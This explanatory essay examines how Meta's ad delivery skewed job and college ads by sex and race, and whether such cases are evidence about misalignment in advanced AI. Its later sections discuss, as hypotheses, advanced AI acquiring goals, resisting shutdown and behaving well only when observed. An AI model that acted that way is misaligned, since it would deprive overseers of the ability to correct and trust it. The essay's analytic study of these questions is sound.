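# Discrimination by recommender systems as evidence about misalignment in advanced AI

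## Recommender systems, discrimination and the alignment problem

Software chooses much of what people see online, including the order of posts in a feed, the products a shop promotes and the job advertisements people are shown. Some of it treats men and women, or people of different races, unequally, although nobody instructed it to. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness advertised real mechanics' jobs on Facebook in the United Kingdom, without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement, while women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses, placed in the same way.

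Such cases have entered a debate about whether advanced AI, meaning AI that can plan and act across many domains at or above human level, might pursue goals that conflict with human values. Much of the worry concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so the evidence has to come from existing ones. Facebook's advertising software is one possible source. It pursued a measurable goal effectively, with a result that critics and some regulators consider wrong. The question is whether this makes it more likely that a far more capable system would also go wrong, or whether it is relevant only to advertising.

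### Objectives, proxies and correlations

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for each user. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), a paper on aligning such systems with human values, says they usually work from the user's past behaviour, the user's attributes and the features of the items. Here the term also covers ad delivery, in which the platform chooses who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser allowed. An employer may allow every adult in the country, but almost no budget is large enough to reach them all, so the platform has to choose among them. It does this by holding an auction each time there is a free slot on a user's screen. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) explains that platforms may consider both the bid and how relevant they predict the advertisement will be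 to that user, so a lower bid sometimes wins.

A system's objective is the measurable quantity that engineers build or train it to increase. On Facebook, advertisers choose an objective from a menu that includes views, clicks and sales. An employer who chooses clicks for a job ad wants good applicants, and users want to see something worth looking at. Software can count clicks, so they serve as a proxy for both. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what people care about, and that is only partly correlated with it.

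Stray and colleagues describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases of a proxy going wrong in recommender systems. Early systems often ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook responded by also counting dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. However, Stray and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

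Sex can enter the calculation without anyone mentioning it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 3 in every 100 men who see a mechanic advertisement click on it, and 1 in every 100 women. The employer's budget buys 1,000 views. An even split between the sexes yields 15 clicks from men and 5 from women, 20 in all, while showing the advertisement only to men yields 30. More generally, if *m* and *w* are the click rates of men and women and a share *s* of the views goes to men, the expected number of clicks per view is

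*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

and this rises with *s* whenever *m* is larger than *w*. A program that increases expected clicks will therefore shift towards men. It needs no data field for sex to do this, since the pages a person follows and the advertisements they clicked on last year carry much of the same information.

The formula also favors a single-sex audience even when the difference in click rates is small. If the rates were 3 in 100 for men and 2.9 in 100 for women, showing the ad only to men would still produce the most clicks. Real systems make predictions about individuals rather than whole sexes, and advertisers compete for the same people, so an ad is seldom shown to only one sex. But an audience that is 96% male need not mean that 96% of the people who might want the job are men.

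Better prediction would not necessarily make the audience more equal. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of a live advertising campaign for small-business owners, cites earlier work showing that when groups engage at different rates, forcing equal delivery lowers the system's performance even if its predictions are perfectly accurate. In the invented example, the program makes no mistakes about anybody and still selects an unequal audience, because that is what its objective rewards.

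Researchers call this outcome skewed delivery, meaning that a group's share of the people who see an item differs markedly from its share of the eligible audience. Others besides Global Witness have found it. Ali and colleagues ran lumber-industry advertisements on Facebook that reached an audience over 90% male. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, lists similar findings going back to 2015.

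Skew alone does not amount to discrimination. Ali and colleagues do not claim that skew is wrong as such, and they think a cosmetics advertisement shown mostly to women is unlikely to have legal consequences. Jobs and housing are different because the law protects access to them. The relevant legal concept is indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the disadvantage.

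Two European bodies have applied this idea to Facebook. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent stereotyped delivery of job ads (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute accepted Global Witness's research as grounds to presume indirect discrimination and found that Meta had not refuted the presumption. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, also found indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the French ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

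### Aligned with whom?

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what the relevant people want it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify who the relevant people are, and whether the mechanic advertisement is a case of misalignment depends on who is included.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, defines alignment narrowly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do", and a misaligned AI as one that is not. Here "you" means the operator, the person or organisation that the system works for. The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, so a system that tries to do what the operator wants but fails because of a breakdown may still count as aligned. It also leaves out everyone except the operator, who may want something that hurts other people.

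Korinek and Balwit (2022) take up that second feature in *Aligned with Whom?*. They read Christiano's definition as largely about what they call direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Social alignment is broader and requires the system's goals to be consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them. Their examples include unfair discrimination by a system that evaluates applicants for jobs or loans.

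Two imaginary developers illustrate the distinction. Ted builds a program to screen résumés. To avoid racial bias, he removes race from the training data, but the program uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and still produces biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, since Ted himself did not want the outcome. Mark builds a recommender system that maximises engagement on a social network. He finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, since the system achieved Mark's goal but harmed other people.

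Korinek and Balwit then retell Mark's story with one change, which is that the polarisation now dismays him. This version is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. The software and the polarisation are the same in both versions, so nobody can tell which kind of failure a recommender system exhibits by inspecting the system alone. One also has to know what its operator wanted, and a company has obvious reasons to describe its wishes in a flattering way after the fact.

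Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, but note that these could be separate parties. They are partly separate in the case of the mechanic advertisement, because Facebook builds and runs the ad delivery software, while the advertiser chooses the objective and pays.

If the platform wanted clicks, the software did its job. A Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in", and by that standard an audience of 96% men might not be a failure. An employer who only wanted cheap clicks would have no complaint, but one who hoped to reach the whole population did not, and may never have found out. If Meta sincerely wants its job advertisements to reach both sexes, it is in the same position as the dismayed Mark, and the system is also misaligned with its own operator.

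It is harder to tell whether a skewed audience is misaligned with society. Korinek and Balwit accept that societies disagree about a great deal, and they call a system socially misaligned only when it goes against choices on which there is general agreement. They think there is general agreement against actively discriminating against minorities. It is less clear whether that agreement extends to a lopsided audience that nobody chose. The Dutch and French bodies concluded that the law covers such cases, and Meta disputes the French conclusion. Even if the regulators are right, the system may not have malfunctioned, because a single skewed advertisement can be aligned with the platform and misaligned with the advertiser or with society.

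### Two readings of the same cases

On one reading, the mechanic advertisement is a small example of a general problem. Equal access to work is a familiar value protected by statute, and by 2021 civil rights groups had already sued Facebook over how employers could target advertisements. The company had the resources to address the matter, but the objective still left that value out. The software worked as designed and gained extra clicks by making access to work less equal. People who argue this way call the result a specification failure, meaning harm that arises because the objective leaves out or misstates something people value. They can point to the wider record of recommender systems, which Stray and colleagues describe as reactive. Designers fix one problem at a time, often after it is widespread, and they tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. Even clickbait,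 a fairly simple and uncontroversial notion, was generally too complex for engineers to capture in hand-written metrics. If values are left out even in a narrow task with abundant data, then an advanced AI acting across much more of human life will encounter many more values that nobody specified, and it will have far more power to sacrifice them. Korinek and Balwit similarly say that keeping a system from optimising one subgoal to the detriment of others becomes more important as its capacity to optimise grows.

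On the other reading, these are ordinary bias harms, and presenting them as previews of advanced AI obscures both subjects. A program reproduced a pattern in who clicks on what, and a company made money from it. The women who never saw the advertisement suffered a real wrong, which anti-discrimination law covers and regulators can order the company to stop. The fear about advanced AI concerns goal-directed systems, which form and revise plans towards an outcome, including in situations outside their training. Christiano told AXRP that his stereotypical bad case is a system working at cross purposes to humanity, one that wants a great many paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. Facebook's delivery software had no plan for the labour market, and none of its critics accuses it of deceiving its auditors or resisting the engineers who could change it. It served its owner,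 so it may well have been aligned on Christiano's definition, and the complaint is against the owner. Using the word "misalignment" for both problems encourages people to think that a company which has cleaned up its job advertisements has made progress on controlling advanced AI, and to treat a long record of biased advertising as evidence for a danger of which it contains no example.

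## How a neutral job advertisement comes to be shown mostly to one group

An employer who advertises a job on Facebook makes only a few of the decisions that determine who sees it. The employer writes the text, picks an image, chooses an objective and a budget, and describes who may see the advertisement (the eligible audience). Facebook's software then predicts how each person in that audience would respond, bids to show them the advertisement, and runs the auction.

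### Prediction, bid and auction

When an eligible person opens Facebook and the screen has a free ad slot, the software estimates how likely that person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the link. Meta calls this the estimated action rate. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) explain in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* that platforms draw on the person's own history and that of similar users. A woman who has never seen a job advertisement for mechanics can therefore get a low score because of what other women did.

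The bid comes next. Advertisers on Meta generally set a budget, and the software decides on their behalf how much to offer for each person. It then ranks the competing advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad quality score estimates how good the image and text are. The advertisement with the highest total value gets the slot. Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities on the right-hand side, and the advertiser sees none of them. Facebook described much the same quantities in 2019, but it then counted a particular user's likely interest as part of quality rather than the action rate.

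Suppose, as a simplified example, that the mechanic advertisement has a bid of 1 and a quality score of zero, and the software predicts a click rate of 2.0% for men and 1.5% for women. Under the formula, the advertisement's total value is 0.020 for a man and 0.015 for a woman. Suppose also that its only rival has a total value of 0.018 for every user. The mechanic advertisement then wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so no woman sees it, even though the predicted click rate for women is only a quarter lower than the rate for men.

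This happens because an auction gives the whole slot to the winner, however narrow the margin. The employer could have reached women by raising its bid a little over a fifth, to just above 1.2, since 1.2 × 0.015 is 0.018. Any bid between 0.9 and 1.2 reaches only men, and a bid below 0.9 reaches no one. But Meta does not tell advertisers what it bid for each user, so the employer cannot know that this higher bid would have reached women.

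The total exclusion of women depends on the rival advertisement always being worth exactly 0.018. In practice, rivals' values vary from one slot to the next. If they are spread evenly between 0.010 and 0.026, which keeps the average at 0.018, the mechanic advertisement wins 10 of every 16 auctions for men and 5 of every 16 for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, two thirds of the audience is male. If the rivals' values are spread evenly between 0.014 and 0.022, it wins 6 of every 8 auctions for men and 1 of every 8 for women, and the audience is about 86% male. The predictions are the same in all three cases, and the audience differs only because the spread of rivals' values differs, which neither the employer nor the job seeker can observe.

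The software runs each auction for one person and one slot, and never compares men with women. The skew appears only when somebody adds up the results of thousands of auctions.

### Eleven jobs, one audience

In 2019, Ali and colleagues provided evidence that Facebook's ad delivery played a part in discriminatory advertising. When the US housing department sued Facebook over such advertising, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" of this. Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, which they ran in sets. The advertisements in each set had the same budget, eligible audience and starting time, so that only their content differed.

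The comparison matters because a single advertisement proves little. If 60% of its viewers are men, more men may have been online that afternoon, or other advertisers may have been bidding more to reach women. Both factors affect two advertisements equally when they compete for the same people at the same time, so any difference between their audiences must come from their content and how Facebook's software handles it.

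Facebook tells advertisers the sex of their viewers but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list of white voters from one set of the state's media markets and Black voters from another. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's report of where they were. About a tenth of the deliveries went to people outside these markets, whom the researchers could not classify.

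The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, including doctor, janitor, secretary and taxi driver. Each ad had five versions with different photographs: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a picture with nobody in it. Every version ran for 24 hours with clicks as the objective. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 72% white and 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The ads for janitor jobs reached mostly Black users and mostly women.

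The figures for race are somewhat less secure than those for sex, because a difference between regions could look like a difference between races. The researchers addressed this for the housing advertisements by running them twice and swapping which race came from which region, but they used only one arrangement for the job advertisements. The housing advertisements still showed a racial skew after the swap, with audiences ranging from about 51% to over 72% Black, so region is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

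The same software sent a list of the year's best country albums to an audience that was 80% white and a list of hip-hop albums to one that was 13% white. Most people would consider that good service. The same process produced the job results, which are troubling because of the legal and social importance of jobs.

### Prediction or reaction?

An advertisement for lumberjack jobs could end up being shown mostly to men in two ways. The software might predict from the outset that men are the better audience. Or it might show the advertisement evenly at first, then show it to more men because men click on it more often. In the second case, viewers' choices would be more responsible for the imbalance.

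Ali and colleagues used a pair of advertisements, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, to separate the possible causes of a skewed audience. When the advertisements contained only a link, their audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding the headline and text changed little. Adding the picture sent the bodybuilding advertisement to an audience over 75% male and the cosmetics advertisement to one over 90% female. In a further test, the skew was present from the start, before users had had much chance to respond. The researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions of men and women had almost reversed, although the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

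In one experiment, the researchers used pictures that people could not see. An image file can record how transparent each pixel is, and the researchers made ten pictures 98% transparent, five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine. They sent the advertisements to themselves to check that the pictures all looked like white squares on Facebook, but a computer could still read the picture in each file.

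The white squares reached different audiences depending on the pictures hidden in them, which should not have happened if viewers' reactions were driving the skew. When every adult user in the United States was eligible, the audience was about 60% male for the masculine pictures and about 45% male for the feminine ones, and making the pictures invisible made no detectable difference. With a smaller eligible audience, the gap shrank to around four percentage points, perhaps because the software had fewer people to choose from. Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook was classifying images automatically and using the result to steer delivery, although they could not tell exactly how the classifier worked.

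This rules out reactions to these particular advertisements as the explanation, but it doesn't show how the software came to associate certain pictures with men. The most likely source is the behaviour of earlier users who saw other advertisements. If so, users' choices still affect who is shown these advertisements, but they are other people's choices. A woman who would have clicked cannot correct the prediction if she never sees the advertisement.

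### The price of reaching women

Prediction is not the only cause. Before the experiments just described, Lambrecht and Tucker had advertised education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and found that Facebook showed the advertisements to more men than women. Ali and colleagues recount that Facebook had more female users than male ones, and that women were also more likely to click. A system that simply showed the advertisements to the people most likely to click should therefore have favoured women.

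Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that the explanation was price. Women respond more, so advertisers in general pay more to reach them, and an advertiser with a modest budget loses the auctions for women and wins the ones for men. The formula can produce this result. Suppose the predicted click rate is 2.0% for women and 1.5% for men, the reverse of the mechanic example, but the rival advertisements are worth 0.022 in auctions for women and 0.014 in auctions for men. With a bid of 1 and no quality score, the advertisement again reaches only men, even though they are now the group less likely to click.

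Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running one advertisement with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. When all US users were eligible, the correlation between budget and male share was −0.88, where −1 would mean the points fell exactly on a downward line. The researchers could not observe the prices themselves, but the result is what one would expect if women cost more to reach.

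Advertisers pay more to reach women, so a small employer can end up with a mostly male audience for reasons unrelated to the job. But this price difference cannot explain why advertisements for lumber jobs went mostly to men and those for cashier jobs mostly to women. The two advertisements had the same budget, and the higher price of reaching women would have pushed both towards men.

### Jobs and colleges with similar entry requirements

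A defender of the platform could still object that lumberjacks and cashiers do different work. If fewer women have the relevant experience or want the job, a different audience might reflect a real difference in suitability. Showing that delivery depends on an ad's content does not rule this out.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed the objection in an earlier audit. They compared advertisements for jobs that required identical qualifications, but at employers whose existing workforces had different proportions of men and women. If the software chose viewers only by whether they were qualified, the two advertisements should have had similar audiences. Their 2024 paper lists this audit among those that found discriminatory delivery on Meta even when the advertiser's chosen audience was balanced.

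The 2024 audit applied the same idea to race and higher education. In the United States, Black students make up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues chose three pairs of colleges, each with one for-profit and one public college. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are. All six colleges offered online, part-time degrees and none was very selective, so distance and school grades should have made little difference to who could apply. The researchers used neutral pictures and text in the ads.

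Meta's software showed advertisements for the for-profit colleges to relatively more Black users than those for the public colleges, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers used the kind of advertisement that the colleges run themselves. The researchers also tested advertisements for three for-profit colleges whose enrolment or marketing practices had attracted legal scrutiny, and these also reached relatively more Black users than those for the public colleges.

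In this case the harm comes from seeing the advertisement. Some for-profit colleges leave their graduates badly off, so people who see more advertisements for these colleges and fewer for public ones may be worse off. Counting how many members of a group saw an advertisement does not tell us whether the group benefited.

The correlations the software learns may come partly from what earlier advertisers did. For-profit colleges have a history of aiming their marketing at racial minorities. In their audit, Imana and colleagues reason that a Black user may get a higher relevance score today because other Black users interacted with these colleges in the past, or because similar colleges targeted them. Such a correlation may predict clicks quite well without being a record of what Black users freely prefer.

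Three pairs is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that familiarity with a college's name could explain some of the difference. Because they wanted to expose any bias, they chose colleges with a known racial imbalance. The audit is therefore good evidence that Meta's software can reproduce such an imbalance between otherwise comparable colleges, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

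### The European tests and rulings

The best-known tests outside the United States come from Global Witness. Its 2021 test in the United Kingdom advertised jobs for mechanics, nursery nurses, pilots and psychologists. Global Witness reported that men made up 75% of those who saw the advertisement for a pilot and women 77% of those who saw the advertisement for a psychologist. It then repeated the test in other countries, and *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes the method used in France and the Netherlands. The group specified only that viewers be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and it chose an objective that directed the advertisements to people likely to click through to a website.

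Across six countries, according to Ekklesia, 90.9% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 78.6% of those who saw one for preschool teachers were women. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women.

There were exceptions. In India only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist advertisement were women, and the audience for the pilot advertisement in South Africa was more balanced than elsewhere, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* notes. These exceptions count against the idea that Facebook applies one fixed rule about which jobs are for women. This kind of variation would arise if the system learned from local behaviour, or if prices differed between countries. But Global Witness had fewer controls than the academic auditors,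 and its results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

Complaints based on these tests led to the Dutch and French rulings. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated the display of job advertisements as a service under equal treatment law. Prakken d'Oliveira explains that this gave Meta a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm was stereotyping people and to take measures against it. The Institute did not have to establish exactly how the algorithm worked, because Meta had to refute the presumption of discrimination.

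The ruling contains one piece of information that outside testers could not have obtained. In a passage that Dotto quotes, the Institute recorded Meta's acknowledgement that "the gender data point can be part of the algorithm". Berty Bannor is a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group that brought the case with Global Witness. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview from October 2026, she says Meta accepted at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which advertisement. That is a stronger admission than "can be part of", and Bannor represents one side. But on either version, it would be unsafe to assume that the software gets information about sex only indirectly, through the pages people follow.

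Bannor also mentions that the Institute did not find age discrimination, although the tests had shown some advertisements reaching certain age groups more than others. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

In its decision of 10 October 2025, the French watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson told Reuters. Neither ruling is binding, though a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the dispute reached it. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the French watchdog can order an organisation that ignores a recommendation to act by a deadline, and if the organisation ignores that too, publish a special report that names it. Anadolu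 Ajansı's article, published a year after the French decision, mentions the three-month deadline but reports no outcome.

Meta's main public defence has been that it doesn't allow employers to target job advertisements by gender. That rule restricts only advertisers' choices, and the advertisers in these tests had not targeted by gender. Meta has had to change how it delivers advertisements only in the United States, under a settlement over housing advertisements.

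### Sorting the causes

The word "bias" covers several processes here, and they don't all bear on misalignment in the same way. People who see these cases as a warning about advanced AI are thinking of one in which a system gets more of what its objective counts by relying on a feature correlated with it, although nobody asked the system to treat people differently based on that feature.

Learned correlation fits this description well. The software is designed to get clicks, and because past data show men clicking more on ads for certain jobs, it shows those ads more often to men. The invisible pictures are the clearest evidence, since they show the software steering delivery using associations it already had. The description fits equally well whether the correlation reflects what people want or, as may be true of the for-profit colleges, how earlier advertisers treated them, because the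 software can exploit both kinds of correlation.

Direct use of a protected trait fits too, though it sounds more like a deliberate decision to discriminate. A program that predicts clicks treats a field recording the user's sex like any other column of data, using it only so far as it improves the prediction. But somebody at the company decided to make that column available, which matters for blame and for possible remedies. Deleting it might achieve little, since other columns carry much of the same information. Nobody outside Meta has measured how much the field contributes.

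The idea that the software uses sex to predict who will click is a poor fit when market prices cause the skew. In the example based on Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, the advertisement reached men even though women were more likely to click. If both click rates were 1.5%, it would still reach only men, because other advertisers will pay more to reach women. Describing sex as a proxy for cheap clicks would stretch the idea, because the unequal prices come from competition among many advertisers, and a perfectly informed system with the same budget would face them too.

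If men spent more time on Facebook than women, they would see more of every advertisement, even if the platform assigned slots at random. That difference would come from users' own behaviour, which the system doesn't optimise for. Differences in what men and women click on would by themselves affect only who responds to a job advertisement. They affect who sees it once the software learns correlations from them and uses those to decide whom to show it to.

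The experiments suggest that most of the skew in the job tests came from prediction. Changing the budget moved the male share of the audience by a little over ten percentage points, while changing the job from lumberjack to supermarket cashier, with the budget fixed, lowered it from 90% to 15%. The comparison is loose because the advertisements and audiences differed, but the gap is large. Only Meta has the data to determine how much of the prediction rested on users' recorded sex and how much on everything else Facebook knew about them.

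## What makes one system's failure evidence about another's

In arguments about advanced AI, people may cite the mechanic advertisement as an instance of misalignment, an illustration of the idea, evidence about how advanced AI will behave, or a sign that Facebook's software would be worth experimenting on. Writers often switch between these claims, although each needs its own support.

### Four claims about one case

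Suppose an engineer at an online shop mistypes a setting, and for one July afternoon the software recommends snow shovels to every customer. This is an instance of misalignment with the shop, but a poor illustration, because a typing error has little to do with why people worry about objectives. It is also barely evidence about anything beyond that shop, and the engineer corrects the setting before anyone can study the failure.

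King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then his food does too. The story illustrates very well how getting exactly what one asked for can be a disaster. But it is fictional and involves no machine, so it is neither an instance of AI misalignment nor evidence about it. It also can't be repeated with a different wish to see whether the outcome changes.

Suppose most AI companies admitted in a survey that they had released products with defects their own staff had reported. The survey would be evidence about how the developers of advanced AI will respond to warnings. But it would not be an example of a misaligned system, help a newcomer picture one, or give researchers a system to experiment on.

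Researchers might also train a small program to prefer men when it sorts invented job applications, so that they can test ways of detecting the preference. Such a program, called a model organism, could be excellent for experiments. But it does what its makers want, so it is not misaligned with them. Because they put the fault there, its existence is not evidence of how often such faults arise unprompted, and it is a misleading example of an unintended fault.

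*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes a related distinction in a checklist for researchers. An existence proof establishes only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time. Anyone who expects the behaviour to recur, or who attributes a trait to the model, is making a general claim and has to justify it. Global Witness's figure of 96% is an existence proof about Facebook's software in 2021, and a conclusion about a system that nobody has built needs much more justification than that.

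### How far an observation should move a belief

The usual way to measure evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

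new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The encyclopedia's example shows that a claim can remain improbable despite strong evidence for it. An American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying during the year. Suppose we learn that the person was at least 75. That was true of 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 and the odds of death rise about tenfold. The chance of death still only reaches about 8%, because it started so low.

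If an observation is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds that the hypothesis is true, however shocking or well documented it is.

### Two hypotheses in place of one

"Advanced AI will be misaligned" is too vague for this treatment, since it covers at least two predictions that call for different evidence.

**Hypothesis S** (for specification) is that strong optimisation of an incomplete objective violates the values the objective omits, even when the developers have had warnings and the resources to respond. The claim is general, so existing systems can provide evidence for or against it.

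**Hypothesis G** (for goals) is that advanced systems will acquire goals of their own and act to protect them. One argument for G is instrumental convergence. On this view, a system with almost any complex task will pursue intermediate goals, such as gaining power or staying switched on, because they help with the task. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, treats instrumental convergence as a hypothesis and stresses that it assumes no malice. A system can act to prevent its shutdown without fearing it.

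Either hypothesis could be true without the other. S would be true and G false if an advanced system ruined public debate in pursuit of engagement but let its engineers switch it off at any time. Conversely, developers might write a complete objective and still get a system with a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation and compares it to a trained animal that learns to behave well only when someone will notice. The report found little evidence that this was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

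### The update, with numbers

Suppose someone gives S a 50% chance, then learns of skewed delivery at a rich company that critics had already warned. If S is true, this outcome is nearly certain, so suppose for illustration that its probability is 0.95. If S is false, suppose its probability is 0.5, since the company may not have cared enough to try, or the skew may have come from the higher price of reaching women. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so even odds become 1.9 to 1, and belief in S rises from 50% to about 66%.

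G is the hypothesis that advanced systems will one day protect their own goals. It is hard to see why Facebook's software would have behaved differently if G were true. Software that predicts clicks and bids in auctions would skew the audience whether or not G is true, so the skew is equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the skew should not change belief in G.

This argument applies equally to people who doubt G. Facebook's software never resisted its engineers, but neither side expected it to, so the lack of resistance is not evidence that advanced systems won't resist theirs.

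The result for S depends heavily on the inputs:

| Belief in S beforehand | Probability of the skew if S is true | Probability if S is false | Belief in S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 94% |

Most of the disagreement is about the third column. Someone who thinks companies routinely ignore discrimination until a court stops them will give the skew a probability of 0.9 even if S is false, and so will learn almost nothing about S from it. A probability of 0.2 would suit a different observation, that a company sincerely tried to remove the skew and failed, because indifference could not explain that failure.

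The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that rough bounds on these probabilities are useful even though nobody can measure them. A person who starts at 50% and is confident only that the likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 3 should end up between 52% and 75%.

There are two complications. The first is that the starting figure has to be what the person believed before taking such cases into account. Someone who arrived at 50% after years of reading about clickbait and biased algorithms has already counted them, and updating on them again would count them twice. The second is that S might make G more likely, since a badly specified objective could give a system a goal that it then protects. Suppose G has a probability of 30% if S is true and 20% if it is false, and that the advertising cases are evidence about G only because they are evidence about S. When belief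 in S rises from 50% to 66%, belief in G rises only slightly, from 25% to just under 27%.

### Why the mechanism has to be shared

S is a single hypothesis about both advertising software and advanced AI, and the calculation relies on that. If strong optimisation damages omitted values in advertising for reasons specific to advertising, the skew supports only a narrower hypothesis about advertising. Whether one hypothesis should cover both kinds of system is a question about analogy, which philosophers have written a lot about.

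Counting the similarities between two systems does not show whether one's failure is evidence about the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with gathering.

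The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, which are the resemblances between the familiar case and the new one, from its vertical relations, which connect the features within each case. She required the vertical relations to be causal, so that the shared features help to produce the predicted one. This is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to points, but the strong correlation made his prediction reasonable.

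Paul Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, but his own model sets two conditions. The known case must contain a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted feature. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it.

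Skewed delivery meets the first condition for S, because the software gives up equal access for more clicks. The explanation requires an objective that omits a value, a conflict between the objective and that value, and enough optimising power to exploit the conflict. None of these is unique to advertising, and there is some reason to think they recur elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the mathematical objectives used to train general-purpose models often capture only part of what developers intend. For example, a developer may train a model to predict the next word but want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. There could still be a critical difference, because a more capable system might understand what its developers meant, which Facebook's software could not.

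The argument for G fails Bartha's first condition. Facebook's software does not protect its goals, so the known case has no connection between optimising clicks and protecting goals that could carry over to advanced AI. Ad delivery and advanced AI are alike in other ways, such as learning from data, belonging to large companies and surprising the people who build them, but these resemblances do not support G either.

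Even between nearly identical systems, only some findings carry over. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied small language models of four sizes, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. Components that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment emerged at about the same stage of training in every run, but their position in the network varied much more. Trott suggests that components closely tied to the training objective are good candidates for generalising. By the same reasoning, the tendency to sacrifice whatever the objective omits is a better candidate for generalising than the figure of 96%.

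### Rats, mice and systems that do not exist yet

Biologists face a similar problem when they test a substance on animals. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a book on the subject by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxic compounds that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Nobody could ethically feed them to people to find out whether humans respond like rats or like mice, and appearance doesn't help answer the question, since a rat looks far more like a mouse than like a person.

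Researchers compared mice, rats and humans one stage at a time. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the compounds extremely well, while rats and humans did not. In the laboratory, human cells also reacted more like rat cells than mouse cells. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and the researchers learned this without tracing the whole process in a living person.

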